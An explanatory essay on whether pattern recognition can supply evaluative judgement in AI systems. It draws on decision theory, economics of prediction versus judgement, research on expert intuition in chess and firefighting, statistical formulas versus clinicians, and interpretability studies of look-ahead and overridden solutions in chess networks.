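# Can pattern recognition ground evaluative judgement in AI systems?

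## What do "pattern recognition" and "evaluative judgement" mean?

In computing, pattern recognition means mapping an input to an output using regularities fitted to many past examples rather than rules written by a person. Evaluative judgement means deciding how good or bad an option is, or which of several options is best, when no given rule settles it. Most current AI systems work by pattern recognition, including the programs that play chess and Go and the language models behind chatbots. People ask chatbots for advice that seems to require evaluative judgement, such as whether to have an operation or leave a job. Such advice is high-stakes when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied whether pattern recognition can supply that judgement, but the question is difficult partly because they use "judgement" to mean different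 things.

### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 people who had the same operation for back pain. Each record lists the patient's age, weight and scan results from before the operation, and whether the patient recovered fully. A model here is a formula that takes the facts from before the operation and estimates the patient's chance of full recovery. The formula has adjustable parts called parameters, which start at random values, so its estimates are worthless at first.

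Training improves the model's parameters. For each record, a training algorithm compares the model's output with what happened to the patient and computes a penalty. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An output of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the patient recovered and 1.61 if the patient did not. The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule about age or weight. If 80% of the patients with a certain kind of record recovered, the output with the lowest average penalty for them is 0.8, so training moves the model's outputs towards the frequencies in the data.

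A formula with enough parameters can also reach a low penalty by fitting quirks of individual records that don't recur in other patients. Engineers therefore train the model on only part of the data, perhaps 8,000 records, and keep the other 2,000 as held-out cases to test whether it has learned regularities that do carry over. They can also use the held-out cases to check calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. If the model gave 500 held-out patients an 80% chance of recovery, about 400 of them should have recovered.

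The held-out patients come from the same hospital and years as the rest. If all the records are of adults, a child is out of distribution, meaning that the case differs in kind from those in the training data. So is a patient whose surgeon uses a new technique. The formula will still return a number for the child, and it will look as precise as any other, but the score on held-out adults gives little reason to trust that number when giving advice.

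A language model is trained by the same procedure, on a very large body of text instead of patient records. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The penalty depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This first round of training favours likely continuations over wise ones, and any large body of text contains plenty of bad advice. One way developers try to make good advice more likely is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to patients' questions.

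### What a piece of advice consists of

Suppose a patient with chronic pain asks whether to have an operation that has an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of paralysis. Without it, the pain will continue. An adviser has to predict the outcomes of each option, weigh them against each other, and reach a verdict, whereas the hospital's model only predicts the outcomes.

To weigh the outcomes, the patient rates life with the pain on a scale where full recovery is 100 and paralysis is 0. One patient rates it at 70. The operation has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which is higher, so the advice is to operate. Another patient has the same scans and odds but has learned to live with the pain and rates it at 85. The advice is now not to operate, though no prediction has changed. On this scale, the operation is the better choice whenever the percentage chance of recovery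 is higher than the patient's rating. The first patient could still go ahead if the chance were only 72%, while the second should decline even at 84%.

Multiplication gives the verdict only if the 70 already reflects the patient's attitude to risk. Decision theorists build that attitude in by defining the number with an imaginary gamble. Life with the pain is worth 70 if the patient would be indifferent between keeping the pain and taking a treatment with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of paralysis. If the 70 only measures how good life feels, somebody still has to decide how heavily a risk of paralysis should count.

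Real patients may not have such a number ready. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 adults in family practices about what would matter to them near the end of life. Living as long as possible and being comfortable with as little suffering as possible both got a median rating of 10 out of 10, although the two can conflict, and the ratings had little to do with which treatments people said they wanted. Doctors can't always supply the missing number. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* studied patients with pancreatic cancer that had spread. Clinicians' own preferences largely matched those of patients who went on to favour drug treatment against the cancer, but matched far less often when patients preferred care aimed only at comfort. Patients for whom comfort care was clearly right were unlikely to be in the study, so the size of the mismatch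 is hard to interpret. An adviser who predicts survival perfectly can still misjudge which treatment is right for a patient.

### Prediction and judgement in economics

The gap between predicting outcomes and weighing them is the starting point of an influential economic account of AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, begin with the textbook model of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker picks the action *x* that maximises

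∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*),

where θ is the uncertain state of the world, *F*(θ | *s*) is the probability distribution over states after a prediction *s* has come in, and *u* is the payoff of each action in each state. The textbook takes *u* as known. Agrawal and his co-authors ask how anyone comes to know it, and they reserve the word "judgement" for the costly process of finding out. "Prediction" they define very broadly, as using information one has to generate information one lacks, so it takes in recognising a face as well as forecasting the weather.

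Their everyday example is card fraud. A bank that knows whether a transaction is fraudulent knows whether to approve it. If the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a thief's purchase through, which no fraud detector can tell it. Similarly, in radiology, a machine may give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but the physician must still decide what a biopsy is worth in either case.

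In the formal model, a forecast is worth little on its own. A safe action yields *S*. A risky action yields either *R* or *r*, with *R* > *S* > *r*, and the decision maker doesn't know at the outset which of these it yields in which state. The probability that it yields *R* in any given state is *v*. Suppose the risky action is no better on average, so that *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* ≤ *S*. Even if a machine predicts the state perfectly, the result doesn't improve, because the decision maker still doesn't know what the risky action yields in that state and so chooses the safe one.

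If *R* = 100, *S* = 70, *r* = 0, *v* = 0.6 and there are two equally likely states, the expected payoff without judgement is 70, with or without the perfect forecast. Judgement alone, if it took no time or effort, would raise it to 80.8, since the decision maker could take the risky action whenever it pays off in both states. Adding the forecast to this effortless judgement would raise it to 88. Judgement does take time and effort, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two are generally complements so long as judgement is not too difficult. The operation has nearly the same structure, with *R* = 100 and *r* = 0, but the economists treat the safe payoff as known, whereas the patient has to work out how much life with the pain is worth.

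That determining payoffs "is not a prediction problem" is an assumption of the model, not a proof that machines can't judge. The economists defend it by pointing out that AI at the time had no way, outside simple closed environments, to infer what people value. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgement negatively, as an intervention that nobody can describe well enough to code. But each time a person overrides a machine because of some hidden cost, the override becomes a data point, and with enough of them a model could predict when people would object. Prediction would then replace judgement in those cases. The economists name some obstacles: people may refuse to train their own replacements, privacy may keep the data out of reach, and some events are too rare to yield enough examples. Rarity seems the most serious obstacle for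 high-stakes advice, since many of the decisions in question come once in a life.

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) keeps this distinction even after the arrival of chatbots, assigning the probabilities of outcomes to prediction and the values of their consequences to judgement. In an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal maintained that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper unless predicting how someone would weigh a trade-off is different from weighing it, which it may be. But machines already learn scores that at least look like payoffs. A game-playing program's value function rates a position by how well the game is likely to go from there, and chatbot developers use reward models, which rate answers by how much people would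 prefer them.

Weighing a fixed list of options also leaves out the work of drawing up the list. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgement into two kinds. "Payoff judgement" is knowing which action to take in a given state, and "opportunity judgement" is noticing that there is something to start or improve. A surgeon who asks whether the patient has tried a pain clinic exercises opportunity judgement, and that may be more useful than any refinement of the 80%.

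### Other definitions of good judgement

Outside economics, "judgement" often means nearly the opposite. *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, defines it as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". This definition is about weighing evidence. Someone with superb judgement in this sense would arrive at the right figure for the operation, 80%, and would be right about four times in five when 80% confident, but might still have no idea whether the patient's pain rates a 70 or an 85. Agrawal and his co-authors would call most of this skill prediction, though 80,000 Hours also includes focusing on the right questions, which is closer to opportunity judgement. On this view, judgement matters most where feedback is scarce, because an engineer can use established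 formulas and a start-up can watch its revenue, while someone trying to prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once has neither.

80,000 Hours contrasts its definition with a somewhat broader one from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who breaks good judgement into understanding and heuristics. Understanding the world lets a person predict where things are heading and what an action would change. Heuristics are rules of thumb about what makes a decision good, such as "try the reversible treatment first". Such a rule combines the two things the economists separate, a forecast (treatments sometimes fail) and a valuation (being stuck with a bad result is worse than a delay). A person who has learned the rule from experience may be unable to say which part is which, which complicates any plan to have machines do the predicting and people do the valuing.

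*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026), a conceptual article on organisations with no data of its own, separates prediction from three other activities. Evaluation means assessing a case against some criterion. Organisational judgement means deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are enough to commit to action. In the operation example, a program that compares 80 with 70 has evaluated the options. The comparison presupposes a wider judgement about whether the patient's own rating should decide the matter, or whether the children who would have to care for a paralysed parent also count. The patient authorises the operation by signing the consent form.

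### Three senses of "ground"

Hill separates these activities partly because a competent evaluation doesn't by itself entitle anyone to act on it. The same point shows that "ground" is ambiguous in the question of whether pattern recognition can ground evaluative judgement. It could simply mean that fitted patterns reliably produce good verdicts. We can test this by measuring how often the verdicts agree with later outcomes, or with the verdicts of people we have independent reason to trust, on held-out cases and preferably on out-of-distribution ones too.

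One might instead mean that judging consists in recognising patterns, so that a system that does this well enough is judging and not merely imitating a judge. A test score alone could not settle this, because it depends on how people and machines reach their verdicts and on philosophical arguments about what judging requires. We would need to know, for example, whether a surgeon who sees at a glance that a patient should not have the operation is doing anything other than matching the case to earlier ones. And if a system gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to the patient's good, many philosophers would deny that it had judged anything.

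Or one might mean that the patterns justify relying on the verdicts. That depends on the evidence a person has when deciding whether to rely on them. A model could give excellent medical advice, but if nobody had tested it, a patient would have no good reason to follow it. A barometer with a good record justifies taking an umbrella, though nobody thinks it judges the weather.

A patient who cannot wait for results might look for a second opinion from chatbots, which is easy to get, but their opinions may not be independent. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that the combined verdicts of nine leading language models acting as evaluators carried about as much information as two independent votes on the tasks tested. If the same held for medical advice, nine chatbots that all recommended the operation would give the patient roughly as much assurance as two independent opinions.

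## Do human experts judge by recognising patterns?

A surgeon who sees at a glance that a patient should not have an operation may be recognising a pattern, much as a trained model does. Early on, psychologists studied such quick judgements in chess players. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, or perhaps fewer. But masters are good at choosing which moves to consider, while weaker players spend much of their time analysing bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

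### What chess masters see

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether masters simply have better memories. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt as much of it as possible on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces left. For others, the experimenters scattered the pieces from a real position at random.

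On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On the random positions, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones. A generally better memory would have helped with both kinds of position.

Chase and Simon proposed that players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, such as a chain of pawns that defend each other. Timing supported this, because pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart tended to stand side by side or defend each other, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as chance would predict. If short-term memory holds about five chunks of four or five pieces each, a master can retain 20 pieces or more. The chunks don't seem to be whole remembered games,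 because in a further test the master recognised four of the nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the others (83% against 79%).

This was a tiny experiment with a single master, and later work has corrected it. Strong players' large advantage on real positions has held up, but they usually keep a small advantage on random positions too. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five boards in a row and found that experts recalled more pieces than the original theory predicted.

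Recalling a position is different from choosing a move. The proposed link is that a familiar pattern brings a promising move to mind, and the master can then calculate ahead from it. Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, as the psychologists Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Simon later defined all skilled intuition this way, as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

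### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied judgement where lives were at risk. They interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently, and at 127 of these the commander had recognised the situation as typical and known the typical response. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, and about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

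Commanders rarely thought of a particular earlier fire. Their memories of hundreds of house fires had merged into a general pattern, which Klein and his co-authors call a prototype. The hospital's formula also doesn't store a list of past patients.

The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from the interviews. The commander first matches the situation to a prototype, using visible cues, likely causes and the current goal. From this match, the commander gets expectations about what will happen next and a short queue of actions, with the most typical one first. The commander may then imagine carrying out that action. If it seems to work, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that fails, moves on to the next action. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a firm that trains decision makers,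 describes this as a pattern-matching loop followed by a mental-simulation loop that is not always necessary.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The usual rescue harness straps on from the front. The commander imagined turning her to fit it and realised that this would endanger her and the crew, while fitting it from behind would strain her back. He rejected a second standard device for the same reasons. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the slender woman slipped through. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. Recognition and simulation had quickly given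 him a plausible option, but not the best one.

A failed match can also be informative. Another officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but the fire didn't respond as expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that the mismatch with the usual pattern had alerted him.

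Some of these decisions involved values as well as forecasts. At one house fire, the commander sent a hose crew in through the house because spraying from the back would have driven the fire further inside. He said that spraying from the back might have been right if the house had been empty or not worth saving. His choice therefore depended on how the fire would spread and on how much risk to the crew was justified to save a house or a life, yet he never compared the two plans. He seems to have made this evaluative judgement mostly by recognition.

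The study relies on commanders' memories of how they decided, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. They did ask about deliberate comparison first, which makes it less likely that they missed cases of it. More importantly, they did not test whether the decisions were right.

### Where simple formulas beat experts

Other psychologists did test experts' accuracy, and the results were much less favourable. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information available to the clinicians and were still more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein also report a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues of 136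 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

The formulas can be extremely simple. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), looked at psychology students whom the University of Oregon had admitted to graduate study. He predicted how the faculty would later rate them with a weighted sum,

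score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃,

where the *z*'s are a student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their college, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With weights fitted to past students, the formula reached 0.38 on students held out from the fitting. With all three weights simply set equal, it reached 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so it is imprecise, but the same ordering appeared in other tasks. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome for each method.

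| Outcome to predict | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The second column of figures is the most relevant to machine learning. Researchers fitted a formula to each judge's verdicts, not to the outcomes, and on average the formula was more accurate than the judge. People often judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula applies the same weights every time. So a model trained only on human verdicts can outperform the people who gave them. But the judges' own weights added little, since random weights with the right signs did about as well.

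The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to be highly correlated. Suppose *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* weight them very differently. But each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

Dawes argued that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own codings did predict survival, so the doctors had recognised features that mattered but could not weigh them together well.

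Dawes also describes a decision that, unlike these tasks, had no outcome to check against. In the 1970s, people in Denver were arguing over which bullet the police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to score the candidates on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally, and the city council accepted the result. The chosen bullet was better than the old one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure. However, all but eight candidates were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The formula ruled out poor options without showing how much an injury should count against stopping power.

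### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain stable relationships between cues and what follows them, which they call high validity. The judge must also have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, Klein had studied its successes among firefighters, and they had expected to disagree when they set out to compare their views.

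Strong confidence does not make a judgement reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he understood each one, even though statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century doctor's predictions about which patients would develop typhoid kept coming true because he was infecting them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands.

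A chess player meets both conditions. The rules never change, strong positions tend to win, and every game ends in a result. Players can also get enough practice, though a master may need 10,000 hours of it. Luck doesn't prevent this kind of learning, since poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they lose some of them.

A weather forecaster meets both conditions for some tasks. Tomorrow's temperature has reliable signs, and the forecaster soon learns whether the forecast was right. Forecasters are worse at predicting hail, which is rarer and probably gives them less practice. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and regard it as normal among professionals. They add that weather forecasters tend to know the limits of their competence and decline to make judgements beyond them.

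An adviser on long-range politics meets neither condition. In a study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Feedback on such forecasts is slow, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein call the task impossible, because large historical developments are too complex. They ask how anyone could have foreseen the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. That conclusion seems too quick, because the experts' failure shows that they hadn't learned any useful cues but doesn't rule out that such cues exist. The same adviser may still be good at predicting next week's vote.

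A similar distinction applies to the pain operation. A surgeon who follows up patients can learn to recognise who will recover. Learning to recognise who should have the operation is harder, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared, or felt, if the other choice had been made.

These conditions explain much of the conflict between the two bodies of research, since burning buildings give clearer signs than psychiatric patients do. Some of the conflict also arises because Klein's field usually compares experts with their peers, while Meehl compared them with a formula. An experienced clinician can do better than a novice but worse than a weighted sum, and the fire commanders were never compared with a formula.

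### From people to machines

If experts often judge by recognition, a machine's reliance on pattern recognition can't by itself disqualify it from judging. But the machine may still be unable to do what the experts do, because human recognition draws on more than stored patterns, including bodily sensation. A fire commander learns to tell that a roof is about to give way by walking on solid and spongy roofs, and Klein and colleagues say there is no way to describe the feeling. Text may leave out such cues. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that newborns had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. When researchers drew out the signs the nurses used, some were missing from the medical literature and a few were the opposite of those in adults. A language model trained on that literature would not have learned those missing signs,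 though a model trained on records of the babies' condition might have found them.

The commander's aims matter too. In one apartment fire, the goal changed from putting out the fire to rescuing residents, and a front stairway that had hardly mattered became vital. The commanders also mentally simulated their plans. A system that goes from input to output in a single pass need not do this, although game-playing programs add a search through future moves. Whether judgement requires having something at stake is a separate philosophical question.

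Research on formulas suggests that a body, aims and the ability to simulate are not essential to accuracy. A weighted sum has none of these, yet it often predicts better than people do. However, people must choose its variables. Modern systems can learn which features matter, but they need many examples. Dawes reports that even in a simple formula, fitted weights beat equal weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases per variable.

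Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for replacing an expert's judgement with an algorithm: an adequate set of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Chess easily meets these requirements, since the position contains nearly everything relevant, the result is clear, the rules are fixed, and a program can generate as many games as necessary. Advice about whether to leave a job has no comparable criterion of success, because two people can agree on everything that followed and still disagree about whether leaving was the right choice.

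## How do game-playing programs judge a position, and where do they misjudge?

The rules of chess determine who has won at checkmate, but not how good a position is after 20 moves, with most of the pieces still on the board. Rating such a position takes evaluative judgement, and for decades programmers supplied it by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how Stockfish, a champion chess program of 2016, rated positions. Its makers chose features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the program added them up with carefully tuned weights, much like the formula Dawes used for graduate students. The sum was accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending. Stockfish therefore also searched possible moves and replies, at about 70 million positions per second.

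In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Nobody managed to write good rules of thumb for rating a Go position, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, so programs had to learn from examples. AlphaZero, which Silver and his co-authors built at the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using only the rules and games it played against itself.

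### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero uses a neural network, which is a formula with a great many parameters arranged in layers, each layer working on the output of the one before. Given a position *s*, the network returns two things:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*).

The policy **p** gives each legal move a probability. The value function *v* estimates the result of the game, where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

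AlphaZero's scale, which scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, already contains a value judgement. Suppose one position offers a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, while another offers a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of losing. Both have a value of 0.2, because AlphaZero's designers placed a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss. But a player who must win the last round of a tournament should prefer the first position, and a player who needs only a draw should prefer the second. In the economists' terms, the network makes predictions, using payoffs that its designers chose.

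Starting from random parameters, AlphaZero plays against itself, and before each move it runs a search to test the network's first impressions. The search tries moves one at a time on an imaginary board, has the network rate the positions that result, and keeps an average rating for each move. It next tries whichever move *a* has the highest

*Q*(*a*) + *k* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average rating of move *a* so far, *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy gives it, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all moves, and *k* is a constant. The search therefore favours moves with high average ratings, and moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

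*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a position that Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, misjudges at first sight. White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen, but Leela's network initially gives White a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing, for a value of −0.70. Its policy puts 64% on a different capture, on a7, and only 29% on the queen sacrifice.

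In a simplified search, let *k* be 1.5 and let each untried move start with the position's own value of −0.70. The search tries the capture on a7 first. The network rates the resulting position at −0.99, so the capture's score becomes −0.99 + 1.5 × 0.64 × 1/2 = −0.51. The untried sacrifice has a higher score, −0.70 + 1.5 × 0.29 × 1/1 = −0.27, so the search tries it next. The network rates the resulting position at +1.00. After these two evaluations, the capture scores about −0.3 and the sacrifice about +1.3, so the search keeps returning to the sacrifice instead of the capture it first preferred.

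When the game is over, the program knows its result *z*. It also has a record of how the search divided its tries among the moves in each position, written **π**. Training changes the parameters to reduce the penalty

(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that *v* rises a little, say to 0.25, which lowers the term to 0.5625. It doesn't raise *v* all the way to 1 because it also trains on losses from similar positions. If the player to move wins 60% of games from such positions and loses the rest, the average squared error is 0.96 at a value of 0.2 and 1.6 at a value of 1. So 0.2 may have been exactly right, despite the win.

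The second term trains the policy to imitate the search. If the search spent 90% of its tries on the queen sacrifice and 10% on the capture, while the policy gave those moves probabilities of 29% and 64%, the term is −(0.9 × ln 0.29 + 0.1 × ln 0.64) = 1.16. If the policy had matched the search, the term would be 0.33. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of particular games.

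The rules fix the value of every finished game, so the method isn't circular, even though the search relies on the same network it helps train. The network can learn to rate positions just before the end, and these ratings make searches from slightly earlier positions more accurate. Each round of training also teaches the policy to produce at once some of what the search previously had to work out.

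In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining only about 80,000 positions per second. The match was not a clean comparison of methods because the two programs ran on different hardware. Silver and colleagues also trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* emphasises that a single method could master all three games, but that a network trained to rate chess positions was no help in Go.

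### How much is recognition and how much is calculation?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated how strong KataGo is with and without search. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. When it chose moves from its policy alone, relying on pattern recognition without calculating ahead, it played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With a search of 4,096 steps per move, it was much stronger than the best human players.

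In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to reproduce the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations, then let it play without any search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) puts the result at grandmaster strength, while other researchers say only that such play arguably approaches that level. The network still relied on search indirectly, because Stockfish had searched to produce the evaluations used in training.

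Pattern recognition can also judge positions that would take a very long calculation to resolve. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a position where its network chose the only move that reached a fortress and rated the position a draw.

Still, a network that returns a move in a single pass might do some calculation within that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were least likely to be enough for these.

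In one example, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until two turns later. This is easy to test in Leela, because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that spoiled the winning line but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. Then they ran Leela on the original position while replacing its numbers for one square with those from the altered position. About two-thirds of the way through the network, doing this for the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest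 effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55.

They also traced how the information travels through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in its input, here the squares of the board. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such links, and cutting the other 4,095 in the same head had much less effect.

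Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the third move from some of Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but the interventions show that some of the information does affect the move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move in a chess network, counting both players' moves. The signal for the seventh was weak but stronger than in an untrained network. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers alternatives. The behaviour also depended strongly on the type of position, and the fifth move's square mattered a great deal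 in some types and hardly at all in others.

These studies used puzzles that favour look-ahead, so they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary play. They do show that learning from examples can produce a short calculation as well as a store of familiar patterns. Calling Leela a pattern recogniser describes how it learned to choose moves, but not what happens inside it when it chooses one. Klein's fire commanders sometimes imagined a plan before ordering it, and a network can do something comparable, though much narrower, in a single pass.

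### Solutions that the network overrides

This calculation inside the network doesn't necessarily determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues examined Leela's policy network layer by layer. They applied the final step, which turns the network's internal numbers into move probabilities, to the output of earlier layers. This shows roughly what the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output.

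The queen sacrifice described above is one of these cases. The table gives the probabilities for the two main moves at different depths of the 15-layer network.

| Layer | Queen sacrifice (wins) | Capture on a7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 73% | 3% |
| 9th | 30% | 7% |
| 12th | 58% | 5% |
| 14th | 54% | 23% |
| 15th (final output) | 29% | 64% |

A right answer in a middle layer could be a lucky guess, because the sacrifice is a capture that gives check, and a crude bias toward captures and checks would also select it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the overridden puzzles and found a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. They looked at puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the right move first just before the last layer. Cutting the one link that Jenner's team had identified displaced that move from first place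 in 29.9% of these cases, and cutting a second, similar link as well raised this to 44.4%. In the remaining cases, the information may have taken another route, or the network may not have needed look-ahead. There is therefore good evidence that the network calculated the answer in many of these puzzles, but not in all of them.

In 87.3% of the overridden puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used Stockfish's old hand-written measures of threats and king safety to see which kinds of move each layer favoured, and found that the late layers shifted from aggressive moves towards safer ones.

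To test whether this shift caused the errors, they changed the network's internal numbers just before the last layer so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the overridden puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, while random changes had much less effect.

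This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the change did more than recover solutions the network had already found. The changed network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the solution. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so making the network bolder in general would also raise its score. The researchers tested the cause in only one network, although they found overridden solutions in several versions of Leela.

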